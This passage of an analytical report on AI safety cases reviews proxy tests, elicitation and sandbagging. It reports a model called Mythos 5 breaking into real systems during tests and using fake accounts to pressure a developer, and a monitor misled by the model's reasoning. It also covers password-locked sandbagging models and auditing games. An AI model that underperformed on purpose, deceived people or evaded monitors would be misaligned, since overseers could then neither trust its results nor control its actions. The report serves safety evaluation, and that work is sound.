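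Anthropic later checked whether one of its AI-based monitors would have caught the malicious software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. So a monitor can fail to flag a model's actions even when there is no evidence that the model is trying to evade it, and a test of deliberate stealth could miss this danger.

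The incidents also complicate DeepMind's premise that a lack of situational awareness is sufficient for safety. In July, Anthropic attributed the harm partly to the models' false belief that the systems were simulated. On that account, poor situational awareness contributed to the harm.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model that attacked the company with the matching name recognized that its target was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued.

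None of these incidents caused severe harm. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it, and the data in the other company's database contained several hundred rows. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and Anthropic found that one set of those safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. DeepMind's premise concerns severe harm under working oversight, so it could still be true despite these incidents. But they do show that a model can harm outsiders without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own.

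At least one incident that summer did involve deception. In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

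### Attacks that nobody has listed

The cyber template also has a necessity premise, because generalizing from the easiest known attack scenarios to all others assumes that every serious attack takes at least as much ability as the easiest one on the list. An attack missing from the list could be easier for the model than any the developer tested.

Some attacks are missing because governments keep them secret (defeater D3.1). Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. An agency could then run a secret test itself and tell the developer only the result. This might well work, but outside reviewers would have to take the result on trust.

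Other attacks are missing because nobody has thought of them yet. The template divides attacks into conventional and novel, and it covers every attack only because it defines "novel" as anything that isn't conventional. All unforeseen attacks therefore fall into the novel branch, which relies on monitoring and emergency procedures instead of tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Procedures for noticing and responding to attacks can limit the damage, but their existence is not evidence that the system poses no risk. To connect the procedures to the claim, a developer would have to estimate how fast a new attack could do damage and how fast people would notice and respond. Without those estimates,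 the doubt that harm could outrun monitoring (D2.1) remains unanswered.

Detection can be slow. The earliest of the 2026 incidents took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search had missed it, even though the incidents occurred in its own tests and it had the transcripts. Anthropic has since added live monitoring, which reliably caught the same behavior when tried on the incidents, so future detection need not take seven months. But a developer generally sees less of what attackers do with its model than of what happens in its own tests.

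For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most of the template's reply fails. The developer can still watch for new kinds of attack and revise its safety case, but it can't observe what people do with private copies or take those copies back. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, and say that its safety case may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modeling. That would help with known attacks that a developer had overlooked, but would help little with novel attacks, which the template treats separately because developers may be unable to foresee them.

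The template also assumes a human attacker. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues left AI systems that act autonomously to future research, calling such abilities speculative. In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody was trying to harm the organizations that the models broke into, so measuring how much a model helps an attacker would not have covered these incidents.

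## Does failing a proxy task show inability at the real task?

Even if a harm requires the ability a developer has in mind, the developer tests only a proxy for that ability. The argument therefore depends on how well failure at the proxy task predicts failure at the real task.

To take a simpler case, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim across a lake, so failing the pool test is very informative. But someone who fails a test of the butterfly stroke may still cross the lake comfortably using breaststroke. The butterfly test is harder than the real task and also narrower, because it accepts only one way of swimming.

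A proxy test can also be too easy. Many people who can swim one length of a pool would drown in a lake, so passing such a test is weak evidence of ability at the real task. This is a problem for anyone trying to show that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't weaken an inability argument, which relies only on failures. If the model passes an easy proxy, the developer can't use that proxy to argue for inability. The developer may then waste money on safeguards the model didn't need, but this mistake isn't dangerous.

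A proxy task defeats an inability argument if a model could fail it and still be able to do the real task. Most proxies are easier than the real task in some respects and harder in others, so a reviewer has to check each difference separately.

In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the real ability. They also require that failure on the proxy should imply that the attack scenario is of no concern, which a correlation alone does not establish. A correlation found in people or in earlier models can hold on average but not for the model under review.

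### Eleven tests of situational awareness, or about three

Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness are versions of one problem, an obstacle that the model can remove only by changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore counts about three distinct tests. A model that is bad at the configuration problem, for whatever reason, fails nine tests at once, and the other eight failures add little evidence to the first.

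DeepMind defines awareness as knowing the relevant facts, using them and looking for more, but it does not argue that its tests cover all three parts. Most of the tests also take place within a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through stored memory or repeated contact with the same people.

Another problem is that DeepMind draws a conclusion about what the model understands from tests that record what it does. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may have missed the obstacle, or it may have seen it and given up, handled its tools badly, or decided not to touch the file. Only missing the obstacle would show a lack of situational awareness. DeepMind did not use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to tell these explanations apart.

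The tests can also mislead in the other direction. In their robotics study, Barrett and colleagues point out that an agent could succeed by trying one configuration after another without understanding its situation. That would make the tests too easy, which doesn't weaken DeepMind's argument.

DeepMind could reply that the reason for the failures doesn't matter, because a model too clumsy with tools to edit a configuration file is also too clumsy to sabotage a company. This has some merit, but it is a different argument, because it makes safety depend on a weakness that AI companies are working hard to fix. It also doesn't apply to deployments where the model only gives advice, and bad advice is one of the three threats that DeepMind considered.

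### Two of the five stealth tests do most of the work

The reviewers put most weight on two stealth tests, covering tracks and evading a monitor. The covering-tracks test is especially useful because it combines several skills, from spotting the opportunity to avoiding detection afterwards. A model with the stealth of the most skilled humans should do well on both tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

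A third test involves breaking rules strategically over many steps. The model's poor result is weaker evidence of inability here, because a model bad at planning or exploring would also fail.

The reviewers consider the remaining two tests weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One measures persuasion more than stealth, since the model has to influence a person's decision. Barrett and colleagues report that the comparison with people had the opposite result on two tasks, probably these, although the human baselines were few and noisy.

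DeepMind itself noted that its stealth tests might be too hard or too specific, and that their scenarios are very different from sabotaging code or research. A test that is too hard undermines an inability argument, because a model could fail it and still be able to sabotage real research. People may also find the test hard, but their scores don't show that it separates models that could sabotage real research from models that couldn't, which is what DeepMind needs it to do.

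The reviewers graded the narrow claims about the tests separately from the broad claims about deployment.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the particular aware behaviors that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
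| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

These grades are informed opinion. The reviewers gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlap. The two graders found that grading forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the grades were "not directly useful".

Going by the grades, the tests mostly support the narrow claims, but DeepMind's safety argument depends on the two broad ones. More tests of the same kind would strengthen the narrow claims without adding support for the broad ones.

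In both sets of tests, DeepMind infers that a model lacks an ability because it fails artificial tasks. Barrett and colleagues rate this shared method as a high-severity problem. DeepMind's argument was supposed to hold even if DeepMind was wrong about one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, but a fault in the method could affect both conclusions.

Barrett and colleagues also see both abilities in a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI company Hugging Face. The incident makes it less safe to assume that a similar argument would hold for newer models, though it doesn't rebut the claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it involved another company's model.

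### Which faults of capture-the-flag exercises matter?

The cyber template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which testers can build for many skills and levels of difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes several ways these exercises differ from real attacks. Simulated computer networks, which testers use for longer, multi-stage attacks, differ from real attacks in some of the same ways.

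Several of the faults make the tests easier than reality, so they are no threat to an inability argument.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the score | Could an able model fail because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise tells the model exactly what to look for | Raises it | No |
| Solutions may have been in the training data | Raises it | No |
| Simulated networks may have no defenders | Raises it | No |
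| The exercise has a time limit | Lowers it | Yes |
| Developers differ in the tools and prompts they supply | Lowers it where these are poor | Yes |

A model that fails even with a clear goal, a published solution and no defenders is probably a poor attacker. The tests' time limits are a stronger reason for doubt, because the template's non-expert attacker has several weeks.

Proxy tasks can also miss the effect of scale. A capture-the-flag exercise fixes the target, while many real attackers can choose theirs. Suppose a model can break into only 2% of the systems it tries. A test score of 2% looks like inability, but a criminal who runs the model against 1,000 companies can expect to get into about 20. A low average score is good evidence that the model can't break into one particular hardened system, but poor evidence about the total harm it could do. Goemans and colleagues left larger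 and more frequent attacks to future research, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the combined effect of many novice attackers as an open question.

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, which shows that the skills involved can carry over to real targets. But these incidents are evidence only about models that succeed. To support an inability argument, a developer would need to know that models which fail the exercises also fail against real systems.

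### Choosing the tasks and combining the scores

Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that their model fails, because commercial pressure favors release (defeater D5.1 in the template). This can lower the score substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can solve 30 of 100 candidate tasks and the developer needs 40 for its test. A random selection would include about 12 solvable tasks, for a score of 30%. If the developer includes only four solvable tasks, the score falls to 10%, even though every individual result is accurate.

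When models solve nearly all of a test, it stops being useful for tracking progress, and developers move on to a harder one. After a few rounds, the tests in use consist mostly of tasks that current models fail, even if nobody acted in bad faith. This is reasonable for measuring progress, but a low score on such a test mainly shows that the test is new.

Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation or a common task standard. Either remedy would help most if someone fixed the tasks and the passing score before anyone ran the model, much as medical researchers register their trials in advance.

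The template also lists the doubt that separate proxy scores may miss what a model can do when it combines skills (D5.2). As Goemans and colleagues word it, failing either set of tasks, finding vulnerabilities or exploiting them, should mean the scenario is of no concern. But a model might be excellent at finding vulnerabilities and poor at exploiting them, and a non-expert could make up for the weakness with ready-made attack software. Skills can also replace each other, so an attacker who gets an employee's password with a convincing email may not need to exploit a software flaw.

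Averaging scores across skills can also hide differences between models. A model that scores 90% on one skill and 10% on another has the same average as a model that scores 50% on both, but the two could be useful to quite different attackers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking at how such abilities interact for users with different levels of expertise.

Simulated networks deal with part of the problem, because the model has to explore the network, gain more access and move from machine to machine in one continuous attack. This gives it a chance to use one skill to make up for a weakness in another. Failure there is better evidence of inability than low scores on separate exercises, and the absence of defenders strengthens that evidence because it makes the attack easier. But a simulated network limits the model to the routes that its designers built in or left open by mistake.

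### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In biology, the relevant question is usually whether a model can help a beginner do something they couldn't do alone. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others work without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without any technical instruction.

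The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data were therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

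This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that, by the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 64% chance of missing it. If the models made no difference, a trial using the usual 5% standard would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. That result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the odds, so it barely helps distinguish the two. It is about 3.5 times as likely if they had no effect as if they tripled the odds.

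After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. For 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached that stage.

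The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The difference was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but people who stay to the end may differ from those who drop out.

### How close was the trial to a real attempt?

In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt to make a dangerous virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. A group that fails under these conditions would probably fail under harder ones.

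Other conditions made the test harder. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, ask for help or work as a team, whereas a determined group could do all three and take a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Despite four hours of training, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

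Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. For example, a model might recommend the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

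The trial's value in an inability argument depends on why the novices failed. If they failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, better models might not help them much. If they failed because the models' advice was wrong, that obstacle has been shrinking since the trial. Hong and colleagues found signs of both, since the models often got DNA sequences wrong but gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells.

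The hands-on part may also be a weaker barrier than many people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the participants grew cells with only the internet, though experts had expected this to be difficult without a teacher.

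### The same question on paper

Models look much more helpful on written and computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of such tests. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and usually did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

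Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

| Measure | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completed the three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
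| On paper: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| On paper: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |

On the virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices with models beat even experts without models, who scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. In one exception to the general pattern, novices without models did slightly better on a long virology design task, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper.

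The two trials used models of about the same generation, so the models alone can't explain the gap. Written tests leave out the physical work and supply well-posed questions in expert language, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then judge whether the answer is right.

Benchmark scores for the models alone are even further from what the novices achieved. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the laboratory trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices had o3 in the laboratory but did not perform at the level of virologists.

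High benchmark scores overstated what beginners could do, which is a harmless error for an inability argument because a developer that relied on them would have been too cautious. But Zhang and colleagues also found an error that could lead a developer to underestimate the risk. On most of their tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models. On one molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. When people ignore or second-guess good advice, their results understate what the model can do. A disappointing uplift trial therefore doesn't show that the model would be equally unhelpful to somebody who used it well.

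### Criticism of developers' biology tests

Critics have mostly objected that the tests are too easy to pass. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and opposed mandating assessments that lack a sound theoretical basis.

The issue became more pressing in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping users with weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence behind such decisions. They found that models quickly reach the top scores on public benchmarks, but that it is unclear what this implies about real danger. They also found that existing tests did not fully resolve the doubts of those most skeptical that language models add to the risk.

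Anthropic had described its step as precautionary and provisional, and cited its models' improving knowledge of the subject. That is a fair answer to the criticism, because Anthropic was no longer claiming inability, and a developer that gives up that claim doesn't have to prove that its model is dangerous. Anthropic's own uplift trials had found that its models gave notable help with planning how to acquire a bioweapon, but Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this type were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

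The same criticism is more serious when a model passes the written tests and the developer claims that it still couldn't help a beginner in practice. The written tests can't support that claim, so the developer needs evidence from a laboratory.

### What has been tried to make proxies more reliable

The template's main remedy is expert judgment about whether the tasks are representative. The laboratory trial shows how wrong expert judgment can be. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 27% of novices with models and 12% of those without would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%, so the forecasters overestimated both the success rate and the benefit of the models. But experts expected too little success at growing cells, so not all the errors were on the cautious side.

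Uplift trials replace some of this judgment with measurement, but they are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot trial with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its paper appeared in February 2026, when developers already had newer models to make decisions about.

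Another approach, suggested by Goemans and colleagues, is to test whether someone who knows a model's scores can predict how it will do under new conditions. If the predictions keep coming true, the scores probably measure something that carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* uses forecasts to connect a trial to the harm itself. Its forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely. No experiment can check that estimate, and the same kind of forecasting had just failed to predict the trial's result.

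In an OpenAI test described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model itself estimates whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen published answers in training. But leaked answers only make a test easier, so using unpublished results strengthens claims that a model is capable more than claims that it isn't.

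Developers would answer the doubt about proxies if they tested several models with different proxy scores on a task much closer to the real activity, and found that every model that failed the proxy also failed this task. Neither of the two published arguments contains such evidence.

DeepMind conceded that its tests might be too hard or too specific. It did not address the doubts that nine of its awareness tests are nearly the same test and that a model's failure to act doesn't show a failure to understand. The reviewers found moderate support for claims limited to the behaviors DeepMind measured. DeepMind could have made only those claims, but they are too narrow to support the conclusion that the model could not cause severe harm.

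The cyber template's two doubts about its proxies remain *conceded*. A developer using the template could greatly reduce the doubt about the choice of tasks by letting outsiders pick them in advance. The doubt about how skills interact is harder to address because that requires testing whole attacks.

In biology, the laboratory trial supports only the narrower claim that mid-2025 models probably did not multiply a lone beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6 in eight weeks. A developer can't extend that claim to a 2026 model without running a new trial.

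## Did the tests bring out everything the model could do?

A developer can pick a realistic task, run the test without errors and still record a score far below what the model can do. In their template, Goemans and colleagues name two causes: the testers may put in too little work, or the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. More work usually fixes the first problem but may not fix the second, so the developer needs separate evidence for each.

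### What testers can change

Testers can raise a model's score in five main ways: rewriting the prompt, adding tools such as a web browser, letting the model try again, giving it a larger computing budget for each attempt, and fine-tuning it. The computing budget limits how long the model may reason and how many commands it may issue before the test ends.

None of these reliably makes up for another. Suppose that breaking into a system takes at least 60 commands and the test stops the model after 30. The model will fail every attempt, even with a better prompt or a thousand more tries. A reviewer who knows only that the testers worked hard for three weeks can't tell whether the model was allowed enough commands.

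Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to document the whole process and give independent reviewers the report and the transcripts of individual runs. They also accept indirect evidence, such as an audit of the company's quality management. An audit can show that a company has an elicitation procedure, but it is poor evidence that the procedure brought out everything the model could do.

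Outside testers may also not know which scaffolding gets the best results from a company's model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a setup guide written for outside assessors who use the Codex scaffolding, and access to the model's raw written reasoning.

### One success in a hundred attempts

The number of attempts is the easiest of the five to analyze. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. A developer that allows 20 attempts will usually conclude that the model can't do the task.

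Now suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts. The chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Most developers running the 20-attempt test would have concluded that the same model could not do the task.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of failing a 20-attempt test | Chance of at least one success in 300 attempts |
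|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 26% |
| 1% | 82% | 95% |
| 5% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | over 99.9% |

Twenty failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a success rate of 1% at the same level, testers would need about 300 straight failures.

Three hundred attempts may also be cheap. The non-expert in the template has $1,000, which buys 333 attempts if each costs $3 in computing.

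The example applies only if the attacker can recognize the attempt that worked and keep going after the ones that didn't. Someone looking for flaws in software can try each idea on a private copy, where failures have almost no consequences. On a live network, failed attempts may alert the defenders. In a biology laboratory, an attempt can take weeks, so few people could make 300. Repeated attempts are therefore a much bigger problem for inability claims about cyberattacks than for those about biology.

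Repeated attempts at a task may not be independent. If the model fails because it lacks one particular fact, it will probably fail in the same way every time. An average success rate of 1% across 100 tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 99. More attempts at those 99 would then not help an attacker.

Developers can address most of this by estimating how many attempts the attacker could make, running that many, and reporting the chance that at least one succeeds.

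### How far scores rise

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate underperformance, but they also measured how much ordinary elicitation can raise a model's test performance. The team came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. Their main elicitation method was to train the weaker model many times over on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then keep the version that gained most on the test.

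Some of their models were honest, meaning nobody had trained them to underperform. Another, Oak, was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that they had trained to do badly at capture-the-flag exercises unless its input contained a hidden password.

| Model | What changed | Test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (honest) | One demonstration of the same kind of task | General reasoning | 10 |
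| Llama 3.1 8B (honest) | One demonstration of a programming task | General reasoning | 10 |
| Baobab (honest) | One demonstration of the same kind of task | Expert-level science questions | 10 |
| Oak (underperforming) | A different prompt | Capture-the-flag exercises | 8 |
| Oak (underperforming) | The password | Capture-the-flag exercises | 13 |
| Oak (underperforming) | One demonstration of the same kind of task | Capture-the-flag exercises | about 35 |

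Oak's results matter most for the cyber template, because that template uses capture-the-flag exercises as its proxy tasks. The password, which undid the sandbagging, raised the score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Undoing the sandbagging can't account for the other 22 or so points, which came either from ability that nobody had yet brought out or from something the model learned during the training. If a developer had set its threshold 20 points above Oak's original score, training on that one demonstration would have reversed the verdict.

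Bringing out an ability can be hard to distinguish from teaching one. On a tic-tac-toe test, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because their opponent always made the same moves and copying the demonstrated game was enough to win. Treating a taught ability as one the model already had is a cautious error in an inability argument, because it overstates what the model can do.

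These numbers come from models much weaker than those of late 2026. A current model has already been trained heavily on tool use and may gain less from a single example. Keeping the best version of each model also slightly overstates the method's benefit. The figures are good evidence that an untuned score can be far too low, but a developer can't correct its own model's score by simply adding 35 points.

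### When should testers stop?

Under the template's most demanding standard, testers stop elicitation once they see no more spurious failures (failures unrelated to ability, such as a badly formatted command) and further effort brings diminishing returns. They judge this on a development set, a group of tasks kept separate from the final test.

Scores stop rising when the testers run out of good ideas, even if the model could do better, so diminishing returns don't show that the tests have reached the model's limit.

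Taylor and colleagues trained another Llama 3.3 model, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model unless it received a password. The testers tried a range of prompts on it, including solved examples and 16 other sets of instructions, some of them Bible verses. Cedar gained less from these prompts than some honest models did. If the testers had stopped there, they could reasonably have argued that returns had diminished. But when they trained Cedar on one demonstration, its scores rose above those it achieved with the password.

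The researchers designed Cedar to resist detection, so it isn't a typical model, but it shows that a plateau in results from prompting is no evidence of a plateau from fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues add the stricter condition that testers should ideally not stop while any known method would predictably bring a large improvement. This rule covers Cedar's case and is the better one, but it includes only methods known on the day of the test, and people will invent others after release.

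### The data that states keep to themselves

Fine-tuning is the strongest of the five ways to raise a score, and also the one where a developer may be furthest behind its most dangerous adversaries. A fine-tuned model's failure is weak evidence of inability if the demonstrations it was trained on were poor. A state might hold a private database of software vulnerabilities that no company has seen, and a model trained on it could do better than the developer's version (defeater D8.2).

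Cedar's quick recovery is not reassuring here, because one demonstration can bring out an ability that a model already has, but a large private database could give it new knowledge. The developer can't fix this by working harder with its own data. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss, they too could use only the data available to OpenAI.

As with secret methods of attack, a friendly government could do the fine-tuning and testing itself, but the result would cover only that government's data, not a rival's.

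This doubt matters only where the attacker can train the model, because the developer has released it for download or sells a fine-tuning service, or because the model has been stolen. It also hardly affects the non-expert in the template's worked example.

Goemans and colleagues mention a related weakness that doesn't depend on secret data. The demonstrations used to train the model may not suit it. A human expert might find a flaw by reading the code closely, while a model that can't learn to do that might find the same flaw by generating thousands of odd inputs and watching for a crash. Training on the expert's method would miss this approach, but reinforcement learning could find it because it rewards successful results however the model reaches them.

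The doubt about effort is *narrowed* for attackers whose money, data and skill the testers can match. A developer can defend a claim of inability up to a stated budget and number of attempts. The doubt remains *conceded* for well-resourced states, because the template's only answer to it is a cautious threshold. DeepMind also conceded that poor elicitation might have lowered its scores.

### The charge of circularity

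Deliberate underperformance is a worse problem for DeepMind than for the cyber template, because DeepMind was testing for some of the abilities a model would use to sandbag. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls DeepMind's argument circular. It argues that a model with even modest awareness of its situation would have both the means and the incentive to fail a test designed to detect that awareness. The model's failure therefore counts as evidence only if it lacks that awareness, which is what DeepMind was trying to prove.

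DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers object that it then treated the results as reliable. It gave no argument for ruling sandbagging out, used no technique to counter it, and did not work out how much the conclusion would change if the model had held back.

A rough version of that last calculation can use the invented figures from the start, where 30% of models have the ability, a model without it fails the test 95% of the time, and an able model that tries its best fails 10% of the time. The calculation now also assumes that some able models fail on purpose.

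| Chance that an able model sandbags | Chance that an able model fails | Chance that the model is able, after it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 31% |

If every able model sandbags, a failure is no evidence of inability and even slightly raises the estimated chance that the model is able, from 30% to 31%. If half of them do, a failure still supports the claim of inability, but only weakly. So the argument is fully circular only if awareness makes sandbagging certain, which the reviewers did not show. But DeepMind gave no reason to believe that the chance of sandbagging is low.

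To sandbag, a model has to recognize the test, work out that a low score would serve its goals, and then fail convincingly. DeepMind means its main claim to hold even if the model is misaligned, so it can't reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no motive to sandbag. It could reasonably reply that a model with patchy awareness would often not notice that it was being tested. But failing convincingly would have been easy, because in most of the awareness tests the model could fail just by leaving a configuration file unchanged. That takes far less stealth than covering up a forbidden action.

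A model that decided to underperform could do so on both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, so DeepMind also can't rely on its claim that lacking either ability is enough for safety.

Goemans and colleagues were less worried about sandbagging, because they thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it and considered it less relevant to a safety case about misuse. But an ability can stay hidden without any strategy by the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge and only suppress it, or that a malicious developer may train a model to fool its evaluators. Suppressed knowledge matters to a misuse safety case because an attacker may recover it. The template assumes that sandbagging and lazy testers are the only important reasons for tests to miss an ability. Accidental suppression is a gap in that assumption, because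 it isn't strictly sandbagging as the template defines it and can hide an ability even from diligent testers.

### Would fine-tuning expose a hidden ability?

Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Goemans and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which changes its internal parameters directly and makes the demonstrated answers more likely, whether or not the model tries. They argue that a scheming model could resist this only after a sudden, large jump in ability, which they concede in the template is possible (D8.3).

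Researchers can't check this reply on a model suspected of sandbagging, because they don't know what that model can really do, so they make models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's true level of ability, then see how much of it other methods recover without the password.

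A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when they came from a restricted subject area. Reinforcement learning also often worked, but less reliably. One likely difficulty is that it strengthens successful answers when they occur, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never produces one. This matters for dangerous tasks where testers can recognize a good answer but can't write one to use as a demonstration. Hofstätter and colleagues also studied elicitation on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

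Those experiments tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew was there. A developer whose model scores low doesn't know whether there is anything to recover, and Taylor and colleagues designed their auditing games to reproduce that harder situation.

### The auditing games

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three performed as well as they could, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked as though it should perform better than it did.

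A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were underperforming, and on which tests. It didn't know how the red team had made the models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them.

The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak, but it accused all three honest models and cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to reproduce the outputs of a real, weaker model. Reading transcripts had worked much better in a practice game with simpler models.

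One method did pick out Cedar. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and Cedar's readings were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its mind.

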